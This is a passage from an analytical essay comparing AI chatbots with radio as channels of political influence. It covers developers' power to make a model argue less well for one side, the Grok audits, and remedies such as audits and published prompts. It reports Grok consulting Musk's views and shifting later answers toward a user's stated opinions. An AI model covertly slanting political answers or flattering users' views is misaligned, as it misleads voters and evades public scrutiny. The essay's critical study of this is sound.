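A media owner's power is its share of everyone's attention divided by the remaining share. An owner with a fifth of everyone's attention has a power of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so its candidate can win even if 62.5% of honest news favours the opponent. If the owner has half of everyone's attention, its candidate can always win.

AI companies seem to be well below these levels. Even if the 8% of American adults who had used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections had all used the same one and given it half their attention, its average share of attention among all adults would have been only 4%. That could decide a close election, but it is far below the reach of NBC or CBS. The figure may grow quickly, and it leaves out people who read news stories or campaign texts written with AI. Apps with different names may also all use one developer's model.

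Competition limits this power too. Developers release new models every few months, and a user can switch between chatbots much more easily than a radio listener could find a new national network. Edwards and Emberson (May 2026) estimated in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a company cannot keep a more persuasive model to itself for long. Open weights do much less to limit a company's influence over its own users, because most of them will never download an open model or check the chatbot's answers against one.

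### When both sides have the same AI

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even if rival campaigns had equal access to persuasive AI, and so could cancel out each other's influence, power could still pass to the companies that build the models. If two campaigns rely on the same few models, those companies can give one an advantage by deciding which positions the models will argue for, even if the campaigns are equally rich and skilful.

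Suppose two campaigns each use the same AI model to talk with 10,000 undecided voters, and each would normally win over one in ten. Each gains 1,000 votes, so the effects cancel out. If the developer's rules make the model half as persuasive for one side, that side gains only 500, and the developer has shifted the margin by 500 votes.

Refusing outright to help a campaign would be the less dangerous form of this power, because the campaign would notice at once, complain publicly and go to a competitor, much as Coughlin found other stations after CBS dropped him. A model that argued slightly less well for one side would be much harder to detect, particularly if the developer had not intended the bias. The supplier's power also depends on whether its competitors behave alike. Station owners converged against Coughlin in 1939, and AI companies could converge through shared policies, similar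 training data or fear of the same government.

Hackenburg and colleagues also describe possible benefits of persuasive AI. If it becomes cheap, small charities and local activists could compete with opponents who can afford hundreds of canvassers. Citizens might also end up better informed, because AI persuades largely by supplying information. That benefit depends on the AI's accuracy, which varied widely between models in their experiments, and on whether the AI replaces something more or less accurate, since much ordinary campaigning is also misleading.

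By making persuasion cheaper, AI also helps people with bad intentions. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. The Indian consultants and influencers often made their use of AI obvious because they feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations. These fears do little to restrain foreign or anonymous propagandists, who can use AI to write in many languages and vary each message enough to avoid detection. The small groups that gain most from AI may therefore be those that would suffer least if they were caught.

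The supplier's power is more worrying in the long run than unequal access, because falling prices will make access more equal but won't reduce that power. For now the danger is mostly hypothetical. The Grok episodes show that companies can tilt answers, but no developer is known to have decided an election by weakening one side's arguments.

### Where the comparison with radio fails

Everyone who tuned in to a radio station heard the same words, so an opponent could answer them and a researcher can still read the transcripts. A chatbot's answers are private. Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts on a social network, but only the user sees a chatbot's refusal. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) argue in *Slopaganda* that generative AI can also tailor propaganda to individuals. The experiments on persuasion give less reason to worry about this,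 since personal information made AI only slightly more persuasive.

A chatbot can adapt to its user even if nobody has asked for propaganda. In the audit of Grok, the user's views on abortion influenced its later answers about gun control, which happened with no other system tested. Such a chatbot would reinforce opinions on both sides, so it would have no single slant that a measure like Adena and colleagues' code of −1 or +1 could record.

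Privacy also removes the shared knowledge that probably helped Roosevelt's listeners trust the banks together, because users do not know what a chatbot has told anyone else. Private answers should therefore be worse than broadcasts at getting people to act at the same time, though campaigns could partly make up for this by telling users what others were planning.

The second difference is that AI models can be copied. A new minister could take over Germany's few large transmitters within hours, but no government can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Copying makes a complete takeover harder, but it also lets restrictions spread abroad. Liu and colleagues found that open-weight Chinese models, too, were more likely to refuse requests about China, so a company in another country that builds on one may import those refusals without knowing it. Users who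 notice the refusals can retrain the model to remove them.

Finally, a chatbot can give political answers that no controller chose. Even when a radio presenter departed from the script, a person had decided what to say. Nobody appears to have told Grok 4 to look up Musk's opinions, and Waight and colleagues believe that state media has so far influenced models largely by accident. Asking who controls the message makes less sense in these cases, but one can still ask who was able to find and correct the slant. In both cases, that was mainly the developer.

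### Possible remedies

Rival providers are the simplest protection, since users who distrust one chatbot can try another. But rivals may share the same faults. Both American and Chinese models gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English, because much of their training text comes from the same web. Competition may also reward companies for telling users what they already believe. If conservatives choose a conservative chatbot and liberals a liberal one, neither company has much reason to correct its slant, and users hear fewer opposing views.

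Published instructions let outsiders see what a company has asked its model to do, but the prompts xAI had published did not include the line it blamed in July 2025. Publication therefore needs to be automatic, or someone has to check it. Even a complete prompt would not have revealed the searches for Musk's views or a slant from post-training.

Outside auditors can test a model's answers regardless of what caused them. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a way to detect ideological steering by comparing a model's answers under different conditions, without access to its inner workings. One experiment used Grok 4's official system prompt as the neutral baseline. That prompt instructed the model to answer loaded political questions from a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint", though some people would dispute that this describes Grok. A method like this can show that answers have changed,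 but people still have to agree on what counts as neutral. Auditors also need developers to keep old versions available, which xAI did not do with Grok 3.

The owner of a public chatbot would not need to please advertisers or investors. Switzerland's Apertus, which public universities released in 2025 with its weights and training data open to inspection, shows that public institutions can build such a model. But a government can take control of what it funds or supervises, as Papen and then Hitler did with German radio. Dividing control among several bodies would slow a takeover, and open weights would let others keep an earlier version running. Neither would help much if most people kept using the official service after its answers had changed.

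A law could forbid officials from telling developers which political views their models may express. But the American ban on censoring radio programmes did not stop regulators from pressuring station owners, and a government that buys AI can similarly pressure developers through contracts. A strict law could also block useful rules, such as a requirement to publish instructions or admit auditors, if companies persuaded courts that those rules interfere with speech. And it would not limit the owners' own power, because a company can rewrite its chatbot's instructions without any official being involved.
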